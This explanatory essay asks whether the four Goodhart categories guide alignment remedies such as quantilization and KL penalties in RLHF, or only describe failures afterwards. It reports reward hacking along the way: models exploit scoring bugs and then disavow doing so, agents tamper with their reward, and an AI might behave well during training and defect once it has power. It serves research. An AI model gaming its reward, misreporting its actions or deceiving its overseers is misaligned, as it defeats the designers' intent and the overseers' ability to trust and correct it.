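# Do Goodhart categories guide alignment research or only describe its failures?

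## What are the four Goodhart categories, and what would it mean to use them?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people or machines optimize for it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know the shorter version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. They often cite the law because most training methods optimize a measure that stands in for what the designers want.

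The two wordings do not quite match. Goodhart was referring to a relation between economic quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such regularities can be real but depend on the institutions in force when economists collected the data. A central bank that begins to steer by a regularity may change the conditions that produced it. The popular wording leaves out the economics, and people now apply it to exam scores and hospital statistics as readily as to the money supply.

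In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms by which a measure can fail when it is optimized: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treated the four more formally and subdivided some of them. Alignment researchers have had this taxonomy for almost nine years. It is less clear whether they use it to choose their methods or turn to it after something has gone wrong.

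The goal is what the designer wants, which usually nobody can measure directly. The proxy is the measurable stand-in that the designer optimizes instead. In the formal version, a system can be in many possible states, each with a goal value G and a proxy value M. A "regulator", who cannot see G, picks a threshold and admits only the states whose M lies above it. Raising the threshold means optimizing harder. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relation between G and M, although in the mildest of the four categories the relation only weakens.

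### The four categories

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The simple model is

proxy = goal + noise

and an option with a very high proxy value probably has a high goal value and also a good deal of luck. Suppose that goal and noise are independent, follow normal distributions and vary equally. An option that scores four points above average on the proxy then owes, on average, two points to the goal and two to noise. In general the goal's share is its variance divided by the sum of both variances. Garrabrant's example is basketball. Height correlates with ability and directly helps, but the best player (in 2017) stood only 6′3″, and a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not play as well. Selecting for height alone overestimates what one gets. In this model, though, more proxy still means more goal on average: four points above average remains a better bet than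 three. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same.

In extremal Goodhart, raising the proxy can lower the goal. People observe the relation between proxy and goal in ordinary cases, but hard optimization leads to extreme cases, where the relation may not hold. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. Garrabrant gives a geometric version, in which proxy and goal values correlate across a set of points, limited to those inside a large circle around the origin. Some points are drawn at random, and the one with the highest proxy value is chosen. At first, drawing more points improves both values. With enough draws,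 however, the circle's boundary determines the result instead of the correlation, and the chosen point lies close to where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal value is zero.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. In the first, the model is too simple for the extremes. A straight line may fit the observed range well because the curved part of the true relation is tiny there, but selection then moves to where the curve dominates. In the second, the relation itself changes beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. Someone who learned the relation between readings and storm damage from moderate winds could not have discovered the relation that holds above that limit, however carefully they fitted the data.

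Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a proxy that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. The correlation may exist because the goal causes the proxy or because a third factor causes both. In either case, raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal leaves the goal unchanged. In the basketball example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height is correlated with basketball skill and starts practicing basketball. Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other examples. Someone who only selects skilled players will still find tall people, so the failure depends on intervening, and Garrabrant uses this difference to separate causal Goodhart from the other categories.

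In one example from the 2018 paper, a teacher alters grades, which changes the metric directly but not what students have learned. The paper also covers subtler interventions, which act on a link between the goal and the metric or on a cause they share. Two tests may correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, both scores may rise, but one score will be a weaker predictor of the other. Garrabrant said in 2017 that he had no good example of causal Goodhart in AI, and thought most AI systems of the time did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem.

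Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent whose goal competes with the designer's for the same resources. Once this agent knows the proxy, it benefits from making high proxy values coincide with success at its own goal. For instance, aspiring NBA players might lie about their height. Garrabrant considers adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. The category also includes, in his account, one of the central fears of alignment research, that a superintelligent AI will do what people want during training and stop once it has the power to take over.

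The 2018 paper divides the adversarial category by where the agent's motive comes from. The agent may have had a conflicting goal all along, or the regulator may create the motive by offering a reward. In one story, possibly a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that in either case the agent does its damage through one of the other three mechanisms. This overlap makes real cases harder to sort.

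### Proxies in the training of language models

Most experiments relevant to the taxonomy use language models and a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and use them to train a reward model. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model rates them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers can also use a different rater, such as another AI system or an automatic check of a mathematical answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that these substitutes are proxies too. For example, a checker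 that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual kind uses the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a one-point lead means about 73 percent, and a three-point lead means about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The resulting score is a proxy in the strict sense because it predicts approval, so anything that went along with approval in the data can raise it. According to Wang and colleagues, a language model can learn an authoritative tone and neat formatting more easily than it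 can learn to give better answers.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimize the same proxy. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The method is convenient for experiments because the language model itself doesn't change, and a researcher can increase the optimization just by raising n. It is also close to the textbook picture of selection, in which one draws many options and keeps the one with the best proxy value.

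To compare weak with strong optimization, researchers commonly measure how far the optimized model has moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the optimized model produces, they take the logarithm of the probability that model gives it and subtract the logarithm of the probability the original model gives it, then average over many responses. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows when the optimized model often writes things the original would hardly ever have written. In RLHF, developers usually subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalize drift from the original model.

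For best-of-n sampling, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 10 responses gives about 1.4, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. The formula can overestimate the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, roughly 0.7, while the formula's value grows without limit. KL figures are also hard to compare across methods. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically produces much more divergence than best-of-n sampling does.

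Past some point, optimizing the proxy further stops helping the goal or starts to harm it, which researchers call overoptimization. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model scores higher on the reward model for new prompts as well as old ones. Lambert attributes the problem to the metric, which was never quite right.

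Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy through behavior the designer did not want. The US standards agency NIST uses the term for models that find unintended solutions that still earn a high reward. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from the independent testing organization METR, describes cases that look like plain cheating, in which systems exploited bugs in the scoring code or interfered with a task's setup to get impossibly high scores. When METR's testers asked about such strategies, the same systems disavowed them.

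Other cases are merely odd. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes one from OpenAI, where a reward model scored outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures higher than comparable outputs that didn't. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and developers fine-tuned newer models on those outputs, so several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

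### Three uses of a category

The goblins can illustrate three ways a researcher might use a Goodhart category, though the details here are invented. First, an engineer could write after the fact that the habit was regressional Goodhart, because the reward model's scores contained an error in favor of creatures and training selected for that error along with quality. This explains the failure, but nobody has to do anything differently because of it. Second, before trying a fix, the engineer could write that because the error is regressional, a stronger KL penalty will reduce quality along with the goblins, while a more accurate reward model will reduce only the goblins. This is a forecast about remedies, where a remedy is any change to the proxy, the optimization, the environment or the oversight meant to reduce a Goodhart effect. Third, the team could build the more accurate reward model,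 leave the penalty unchanged, and give the diagnosis as its reason.

Researchers use a Goodhart category descriptively when they explain a failure with it, and prescriptively when they use it to predict how a remedy will perform or to choose one. In both prescriptive uses, the category gives them a reason to prefer some remedies to others before they see the results.

The text of a paper can show whether it uses the categories to describe failures or to guide research. Description usually appears as a category label in a discussion section, as when Gao and colleagues match the four categories to results they have already reported. A forecast that differs by category is better evidence of guidance, and the same paper contains one. They reason that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback should reduce the losses they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart but leave regressional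 losses unchanged. The clearest evidence would be a design decision justified by a category, such as researchers writing that they adopted one remedy or dropped another because they expected extremal rather than, say, adversarial Goodhart.

A passage uses a category only if the category affects what the passage predicts or recommends. A researcher who had never heard of the four categories could predict that "too much optimization will eventually hurt", because that follows from the popular wording of Goodhart's law. A rough test is to swap the label, for example by replacing "extremal" with "adversarial". If the choice of remedy would stay the same, the category did not guide it.

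Counting how often papers name the categories could understate or overstate the taxonomy's influence. Some researchers may think in these categories every day without naming them, while others may find a remedy by trial and error and add the label when they write up the work. Still, outsiders can check what researchers publish, and a paper whose main contribution is a remedy has an obvious place to explain the reason behind it. If such a paper doesn't mention the categories, that is stronger evidence that they didn't guide the work than the same omission in a survey or a benchmark would be.

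The distinction matters because the two kinds of use call for different evidence. Dividing pneumonia into bacterial and viral helps doctors choose a treatment, since antibiotics work only on the bacterial kind. Other classifications can be useful for discussion and teaching without changing what anyone prescribes. Manheim and Garrabrant thought that discussion of these failures suffered from ambiguous terms, and hoped that their categories would be "useful to explain" situations in policy, machine learning and alignment. The categories can do that even if no laboratory uses them to choose a remedy.

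If the categories also guide research, then some remedies, or some expectations about remedies, would have been different without them. This is plausible, since Garrabrant suggested remedies for each category from the start. But a label that fits a failure is not evidence that the categories guide research, and neither is a long list of citations.

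## Did the authors mean the categories to guide the choice of remedy?

Garrabrant meant the categories to guide the choice of remedy, at least in 2017. In the introduction to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he says he will explain how to mitigate each effect, and he ends the discussion of every category with a few lines under the heading "Mitigation". The advice differs between categories, sometimes sharply.

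### The advice in the 2017 post

Someone facing only regressional Goodhart should still choose the option with the highest proxy value. If they can also choose the proxy, they should look for one that correlates more closely with the goal. Garrabrant also suggests using a second proxy, whose errors are independent of the first one's, to estimate how good the option chosen using the first is. Machine learning researchers already do this when they set aside some of their data for testing.

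One way to avoid causal Goodhart is to choose among existing options instead of changing them. For example, picking an algorithm by its score on some test inputs doesn't change how well it performs. When someone has to change the proxy, Garrabrant advises first working out the causal structure with statistical methods and checking that the proxy causes the goal.

For extremal Goodhart he names two techniques, quantilization and regularization. Regularization usually means adding a penalty for straying too far, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Quantilization is explained below. Both follow the general rule of choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it leads to conditions drastically different from those in which people learned to trust the proxy.

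The advice on adversarial Goodhart is the weakest, and Garrabrant admits that researchers understand very little about it. One suggestion is to keep the proxy secret, as an employer can with the metrics it uses to judge employees, but this probably won't work against a superintelligent adversary. The other is to pick a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have no room to interfere. Suppose the real goal is complicated and includes going to Mars. A complicated search for a good plan might turn up one that an adversary planted, such as building a superintelligence that gets people to Mars and also kills them. If the proxy is simply to reach Mars as fast as possible, the adversary's additions might slow the plan down, and a faster plan without them would win. Garrabrant stresses that this is "not a good plan" and "just all I have". It is also vulnerable to extremal Goodhart,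 because the fastest trip would probably involve acceleration that no passenger could survive.

Garrabrant plainly uses the categories to prescribe remedies. An engineer who mistook an adversarial problem for an extremal one would be advised to hold back instead of optimizing as hard as possible. Garrabrant doesn't say what to do when both problems are present, although the Mars example shows that the remedy for one can cause a fatal failure through the other.

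### What the 2018 paper left out

A few months later, Manheim and Garrabrant dropped the mitigation advice from all four categories. They instead added subcategories, most with a simple model, and described causal mistakes that lead only to regressional or extremal effects. This fits their hope that the paper would be "useful to explain many situations".

A few practical warnings remain. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills has to remember that the windmills will slow the wind. The authors also divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds, but leave the obvious practical use of this division to the reader. More data from ordinary conditions might repair an oversimplified model, but it wouldn't help if the relation changes at the extremes.

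In the same year, Manheim (2018) used three of the four categories to recommend remedies in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, while calling the views provisional. Manheim treats regressional and extremal Goodhart as much the same problem, that of optimizing too hard. Manheim says designers can limit the system's optimization power or let people keep correcting the metric, and should check with an outside source before the system moves into unfamiliar territory.

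Manheim worries more about causal Goodhart, because this kind of caution may not catch it. One popular proposal is to build AI systems that minimize their impact on the world, but such a system would predict its impact with the same faulty causal model that produced the bad decision. A government might kill birds because they eat crops, without realizing that the birds also eat other pests. Its estimate of the side effects would be wrong for the same reason as the policy. People who approve plans by their projected outcomes would miss the problem too. Manheim therefore expects impact minimization to fail against causal mistakes, and expects those mistakes to appear once systems are fully deployed, because limited tests rarely include the complicated causes that matter.

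Manheim also doubts Garrabrant's remedy for causal Goodhart. He argues that working out causal structure is computationally hard, and that even randomized trials can't do it well unless they test every combination of factors. When a commenter questioned the claim about computational hardness, Manheim replied that complexity theory was outside his field. The argument about impact doesn't depend on that claim, and it is a good example of how a category can rule out a remedy, because a method that may work against overoptimization fails when the error lies in the causal model.

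Manheim's later, longer discussion of remedies mostly leaves out the four categories. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) advises people who design metrics for universities, companies and governments. It cites the 2018 taxonomy but sorts the problems differently, into unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misused correlation and incoherent goals. It compares remedies such as secrecy, randomization and limits on maximization by their effects on cost, speed, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption. Secrecy, for instance, works best for something used once and then replaced, like a school exam, because people gradually work out what a secret metric rewards. A diagnosis of adversarial Goodhart would give a university a reason to consider secrecy, but the university would still need to find out whether its staff would accept being judged by a secret rule.

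### Does a regressional diagnosis settle what to do?

For regressional Goodhart, Manheim wanted to limit optimization, while Garrabrant said to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value. A small calculation shows when Garrabrant is right.

When goal and noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, options A and B with proxy values of 4 and 3 have expected goal values of 2 and 1.5, so A is the better choice. Picking between them at random would lower the expected result with no benefit in this model. A second measurement of A with fresh noise would average 2, so a second proxy can expose the overestimate in the first. Averaging two such measurements for every option would give a more accurate proxy, raising the goal's share of the proxy's variance from a half to two thirds.

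Now suppose that A's score has a higher noise variance of 3. The goal then accounts for only a quarter of the score's variance, so A's expected goal value falls to 4 × 1/4 = 1. B's stays at 1.5, so B is now the better choice, as it is whenever A's noise variance exceeds about 1.7. The problem is still regressional Goodhart, but the advice to take the highest score is now wrong. The remedy is to discount each score according to its reliability, which requires knowing how noisy each score is.

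*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to understanding agents that are part of the world they act on, recommends this kind of correction, known as a Bayes estimate. In its example, the goal again has variance 1, but the proxy equals the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. An option with a proxy value of 9.5 almost certainly has a goal value of −0.5, with 10 added. One with a proxy value of −9 almost certainly has a goal value of 1, with 10 subtracted. The second option is therefore better despite its much lower proxy value, and someone who knows the distribution of the noise can remove nearly all of it.

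*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (2019) argues that regressional Goodhart should not count as Goodhart's law, because a proxy with ordinary noise was imperfect before anyone optimized it and gets no worse as a measure afterwards. This is a fair point about the name, and it also suggests why the category offers so little help with remedies. People with a poor measure would want a better one whether or not they had heard of Goodhart. The category is more useful as a warning that holding back on optimization is wasteful when the noise is the same for every option.

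### How quantilization limits the damage

The remedy for extremal Goodhart is to limit how hard the agent optimizes, and quantilization is the most precise version of it. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the method as a replacement for agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes the procedure. The designer begins with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example one that gives each action the probability that a human would take it. The agent ranks these actions by the proxy and discards all but the top share, say 1 percent. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

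If one of 10,000 equally likely actions does 10,000 units of hidden damage, choosing at random does 1 unit of damage on average. When the harmful action also has the highest proxy value, an agent that maximizes the proxy will certainly take it and do all 10,000 units of damage. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent chooses among 100 actions, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of taking the harmful one, and its expected damage is 100 units.

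The same reasoning works in general. Choosing only from the top 1 percent makes any single action at most 100 times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the original distribution. For the top 10 percent, the limit is 10 times. The method is attractive against extremal Goodhart, where the danger lies in cases nobody has observed, because the designer doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous.

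But the guarantee is only as good as the original distribution. If ordinary actions already have an expected cost of 1 million, a limit of 100 million doesn't make the system safe. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. They also worry that a designer can keep narrowing the top share and see performance improve each time, while the risk grows until the system suddenly fails. And nothing in a quantilizer's design specifically leads it to build successors that are also quantilizers.

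Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee applies by splitting what the designer wants into a stated reward and a hidden remainder. If the remainder can be very negative but has an upper limit, quantilization offers the best guaranteed performance. Without an upper limit, the guarantee disappears, because large hidden benefits among ordinary actions could cancel out large hidden harms among the top-scoring ones, so the average would look fine while the top 1 percent was terrible. Pure imitation of the human demonstrations, or in some versions pure optimization, then has the better guarantee. An engineer who knows only that a failure is "extremal" cannot tell which situation they are in.

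Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple environments, training them to imitate only the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, and the proxy was how far right the car was. In another, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers raised the score in a way the designer did not want. In all three, agents that maximized the proxy scored well on it but badly on the real task, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizers did clearly better only with the hopping robot, where the theory offered no guarantee. They did worse in the other two environments, though only slightly in pinball, the one where the theory did offer a guarantee. With learned approximations and a few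 hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, the theory did not predict well which environment would suit the method.

Garrabrant listed regularization beside quantilization, but the two can behave very differently. Carey proves that some methods that mix imitation and optimization have no limit on their losses. When the range of actions is continuous, these include methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of the two. An engineer who had correctly diagnosed extremal Goodhart would still have to choose between regularization and quantilization.

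The category does help predict whether quantilization would work against an opponent. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, expects quantilization to help prevent accidental overoptimization but not to defend against agents that exploit the system. This makes sense, since an opponent who can influence which actions look ordinary, or which ones score well, can fill the top 1 percent with harmful actions. We should therefore expect quantilization to help more with extremal Goodhart than with adversarial Goodhart.

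Google DeepMind's researchers have since given another reason not to limit the amount of optimization. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they cite Taylor's work and accept its intuition that a system needs more optimization to discover reward hacking than to discover the intended behavior. But they expect such limits to hamper the agent too much by restricting all of its planning.

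### Two attempts to match categories with remedies

*Embedded Agency* is the closest thing to an update of the 2017 advice, since Garrabrant co-wrote it. Demski and Garrabrant offer the Bayes estimate for regressional Goodhart but say it often isn't available. It may be impossible to calculate in practice, and it can be trusted only if the designer considered the true state of the world as a possibility. The same correction would in principle handle extremal Goodhart, but a hard search for options that look good under a particular set of beliefs is likely to find ones that those beliefs are wrong about. They therefore turn to quantilization for extremal Goodhart.

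Their example of causal Goodhart is trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella. The only protection they see is for the agent to reason correctly about what would happen if it acted differently, which is one of the unsolved problems in their survey. They give no remedy for adversarial Goodhart, but say it matters even without an outside enemy, because a search through a large enough space of possibilities will come across some that are adversarial agents.

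Demski and Garrabrant also put the categories in a rough order. As optimization gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, then causal, extremal and adversarial ones. They conclude that solving some of the four is no reason to think one has overcome Goodhart's law. If the order is right, it is useful to anyone testing a remedy on a weak system, because success there is little evidence that the remedy will prevent the failures that come later. They offer the order as a rule of thumb, without experimental evidence.

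The most ambitious attempt outside Garrabrant's circle was Krakovna and Kumar's *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), which connected the taxonomy to an older one that divides AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification is about telling the system what to do, and the older scheme distinguishes what the designer ideally wants, the objective the designer writes down, and the objective the system's behavior reveals. Krakovna and Kumar added two intermediate stages, the best objective that the chosen formal language can express and the code that actually runs, and a failure can enter at each step.

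| Where the failure enters | Typical problem | Goodhart category | Existing remedies they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ideal to the best expressible objective | The formal language is too limited | Regressional | None |
| From there to the written objective | Specification gaming, side effects | Extremal | Quantilization, inverse reward design, impact measures |
| From the written objective to the running code | Tampering with the reward | Causal | Approval-direction, counterfactual variables |
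| From the running code to actual behavior | Robustness problems, such as unsafe exploration | None assigned | None |

The two extremal problems match the two kinds of extremal Goodhart in the 2018 paper. In a boat-racing game, an agent went in circles hitting the same reward blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and Kumar call this a change of regime, because the designer had considered only boats that follow the track. A robot that breaks a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases is a case of an insufficient model.

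Krakovna and Kumar describe the extremal remedies as ways of taking the proxy less literally. Quantilization adds uncertainty. Inverse reward design treats the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in familiar situations and avoids applying it to new ones. Impact measures penalize changes to things that the designer forgot to mention. Tampering needs different remedies. In one of their examples, an agent that should deliver diamonds can change its reward function so that it rewards rocks. The remedies for tampering remove the agent's incentive to interfere, for instance by rewarding actions that an overseer approves of. The need for separate remedies fits Manheim's warning that limiting impact won't fix causal mistakes, although Manheim meant misunderstandings of the world and Krakovna and Kumar mean interference with the reward.

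They hoped that a consistent classification would help people develop solutions for "entire classes of problems", including problems that nobody has identified yet. This aim is more ambitious than the 2018 paper's. If it were achieved, an engineer who met a new failure could find its category in the table and see what to try.

Krakovna and Kumar were unsure whether their first boundary separates regressional from extremal Goodhart, since a badly chosen formal language could be wrong in systematic ways and cause extremal failures as well. They also could not find a place for adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary can exploit any difference between what the designer wants and what the system optimizes, and so might enter almost anywhere. The categories whose boundaries they doubted most were therefore regressional, which has no remedies in the table, and adversarial, which is not in the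 table at all.

### Remedies older than the categories

Most of these remedies existed before the taxonomy, which Garrabrant published on December 30, 2017. MIRI announced quantilizers in November 2015, and Taylor's paper on them appeared at a workshop in 2016. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had already studied quantilizing agents as a defense against faulty rewards. Krakovna placed the remedy under extremal Goodhart two years later. Carey reports that another group reinvented quantilization in 2017 for planning with a learned model of the world, where a plan's predicted performance served as the proxy.

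The other categories have similar histories. Demski and Garrabrant identify regressional Goodhart with the optimizer's curse, which the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described in 2006. Researchers were setting aside test data long before that, and inverse reward design also dates from 2017. Krakovna and Kumar introduce their lists as current solutions, so they were sorting remedies that others had already found.

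A taxonomy would still be useful if it helped researchers choose the right existing remedy, even if that remedy came first. The dates rule out only the stronger claim that the categories originally led researchers to these remedies.

The very simple proxy for adversarial Goodhart is the only suggestion in the 2017 post without an obvious predecessor, and Garrabrant disowned it in the same paragraph. Manheim's follow-up contains better candidates for new advice. He presented four of its six conclusions as restatements of what AI safety researchers already knew. The other two, which he considered less appreciated, are that causal Goodhart mistakes will mostly appear after deployment and that minimizing impact won't prevent them.

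## Can a researcher tell which category a failure belongs to?

A researcher has to identify a failure's category before using it to choose a remedy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives two tests. Causal Goodhart goes away if the researcher only samples cases instead of intervening. Extremal Goodhart goes away when proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution (a two-variable bell curve), while regressional Goodhart remains. Garrabrant gives no test for adversarial Goodhart. He says only that extremal effects need no adversary, and that an adversary may exploit them because a few extreme cases are easier to manipulate than all cases.

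### Running the tests on a language model

Causal Goodhart seems easy to test for by comparing reinforcement learning, which changes the model, with best-of-n sampling, which does not. A failure that appears only under reinforcement learning would be causal. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with both methods, so by this test at least some of it was not causal.

But reinforcement learning may not count as an intervention either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for where training with a KL penalty would end if the optimization were perfect:

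new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and one response scores two points higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities grows about sevenfold. This only reweights responses the original model could already have written, so it is a softer form of selection. Real training falls short of this ideal, but it still raises the proxy by making some responses more common. Editing a finished response or tampering with the score itself would be a clearer example of intervention.

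The test can also give the wrong answer. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a mistake about causes can lead to extremal or worse regressional effects when the regulator selects instead of intervening. Suppose the regulator has overlooked a third factor that drives both the metric and the goal. Among cases where that factor has the same value, the metric doesn't predict the goal, so selecting further on the metric achieves nothing. The failure remains after the switch to sampling, and the test would rule out causal Goodhart even though the original error was about causes.

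The test for extremal Goodhart describes a mathematical model, since nobody can make a language model's responses follow a normal distribution. A researcher can only reason backwards from results. Under a normal distribution, the expected goal value rises steadily with the proxy, so a goal value that falls as the proxy rises rules out that distribution. Gao and colleagues reason this way, but they note that the fall could come from either noise with an unusual distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect.

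El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result of hard optimization depends on how often very large errors occur between the measure and the goal (the tail of the discrepancy). If the tail is long, optimizing the measure can become useless or even harmful.

A calculation shows how this blurs the categories. Suppose goal and noise are independent with mean 0, and the goal has a standard deviation of 1. The noise also has a standard deviation of 1 in 999 out of 1,000 responses, but 10 in the remaining one. A response with a proxy value of 4 then has an expected goal value of about 2, as in the normal case. The expected goal value falls to about 1.6 at a proxy value of 6 and below 0.1 at 8, because a score that high nearly always belongs to one of the rare noisy responses. This is regressional Goodhart by definition, since selection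 picks out noise that is unrelated to the goal. It also looks extremal, since the highest scores come from a different process than ordinary ones and selecting for still higher scores lowers the expected goal value. Limiting optimization would help whichever category the failure is assigned to.

This would also be hard to predict. Someone who checked 200 ordinary responses would have about an 82 percent chance of finding none of the noisy ones. Demski and Garrabrant compare regressional Goodhart to interpolating within known data and extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond it. They consider extremal effects harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as a system is scaled up. Most of the data that would identify an extremal failure therefore comes from after the failure.

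Statistics on the proxy and the goal may not help a researcher identify adversarial Goodhart, because the adversary works through the other Goodhart mechanisms. The researcher would need evidence about the agent's aims, such as a model behaving differently when it believes nobody is checking.

### A model that pads its answers

Padding is a common failure in RLHF, and Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two Goodhart categories. In their extremal example, longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, so it learned to reward length without limit, even though extra length stops improving answers beyond some point. In their causal example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better. The reward model learns to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

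The causal example fits Garrabrant's test poorly. If informative answers tend to be longer, picking the longest of several naturally written answers should tend to pick an informative one. Length should become a poor guide only when something lengthens answers without making them more informative. Yet Gao and colleagues describe *selecting* on length. They treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart and expect the two to look alike in their experiments.

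The remedy depends on the category. If the padding is extremal, the early lengthening improves the answers, and the engineer should stop training or strengthen the KL penalty before answers get longer than those the reward model learned from. If it is causal, even the first extra sentence adds nothing useful, and the engineer should correct the reward model's bias toward length.

An experiment could separate the two before anyone picks a remedy. Researchers would first collect many answers to each question from the original model, without specifying a length, and have people rate them to see whether the longer ones are better. They would then have the model answer the same questions at randomly assigned lengths, such as 100, 200, 400 or 800 words, and have people rate those answers too. Because raters may also prefer longer answers, they should check the content as well as give an overall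 impression.

| | If padding is extremal | If padding is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally longer answers | Better up to some length, then no better or worse | Better |
| Answers assigned a greater length | Better up to some length, then no better or worse | No better at any length |
| Remedy to try first | Limit optimization | Correct the reward model |

If neither comparison favors longer answers, length was never a good sign of quality, and the reward model simply needs better data.

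The researchers would also want to know how much length alone raises the reward model's scores. Comparing its average scores for long and short answers wouldn't show this, because long answers may also differ in tone or accuracy. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite an answer to change one attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original. Rewriting tends to fix typos and tidy the formatting, but these side effects should cancel because both versions have been rewritten. The paper's proof assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for length, since shortening an answer tends to remove content and lengthening it tends to add some.

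More preference data could not replace the experiment. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many reward functions fit the same set of human choices, and that a feature that matters can be indistinguishable from one that merely correlates with quality. They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or removes something useful. In their proof, the same correction to the same reward model has different outcomes when only the starting language model changes. Researchers would therefore also have to examine what the trained model writes, since examining the reward model alone is not enough.

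Lamparth and colleagues show how easily a correction can mislead. When they penalized length while training a small Llama model, its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. An engineer who saw only the accuracy might decide that length had been valuable. Lamparth and colleagues conclude instead that the optimization pressure moved from length to confidence, because a length penalty discourages hedging.

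In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already run something close to the comparison between selecting and intervening. They picked the longest of eight answers from a model, and separately trained the model with a reward that depended only on length. Language models simulating human judges then compared the answers from each method with the original model's ordinary answers.

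| Setting | Longest of eight: average tokens | Longest of eight: win rate | Trained on length: average tokens | Trained on length: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 141 | 48% | 118 | 56% |
| Technical questions | 249 | 57% | 252 | 59% |
| Conversations | 117 | 52% | 98 | 64% |

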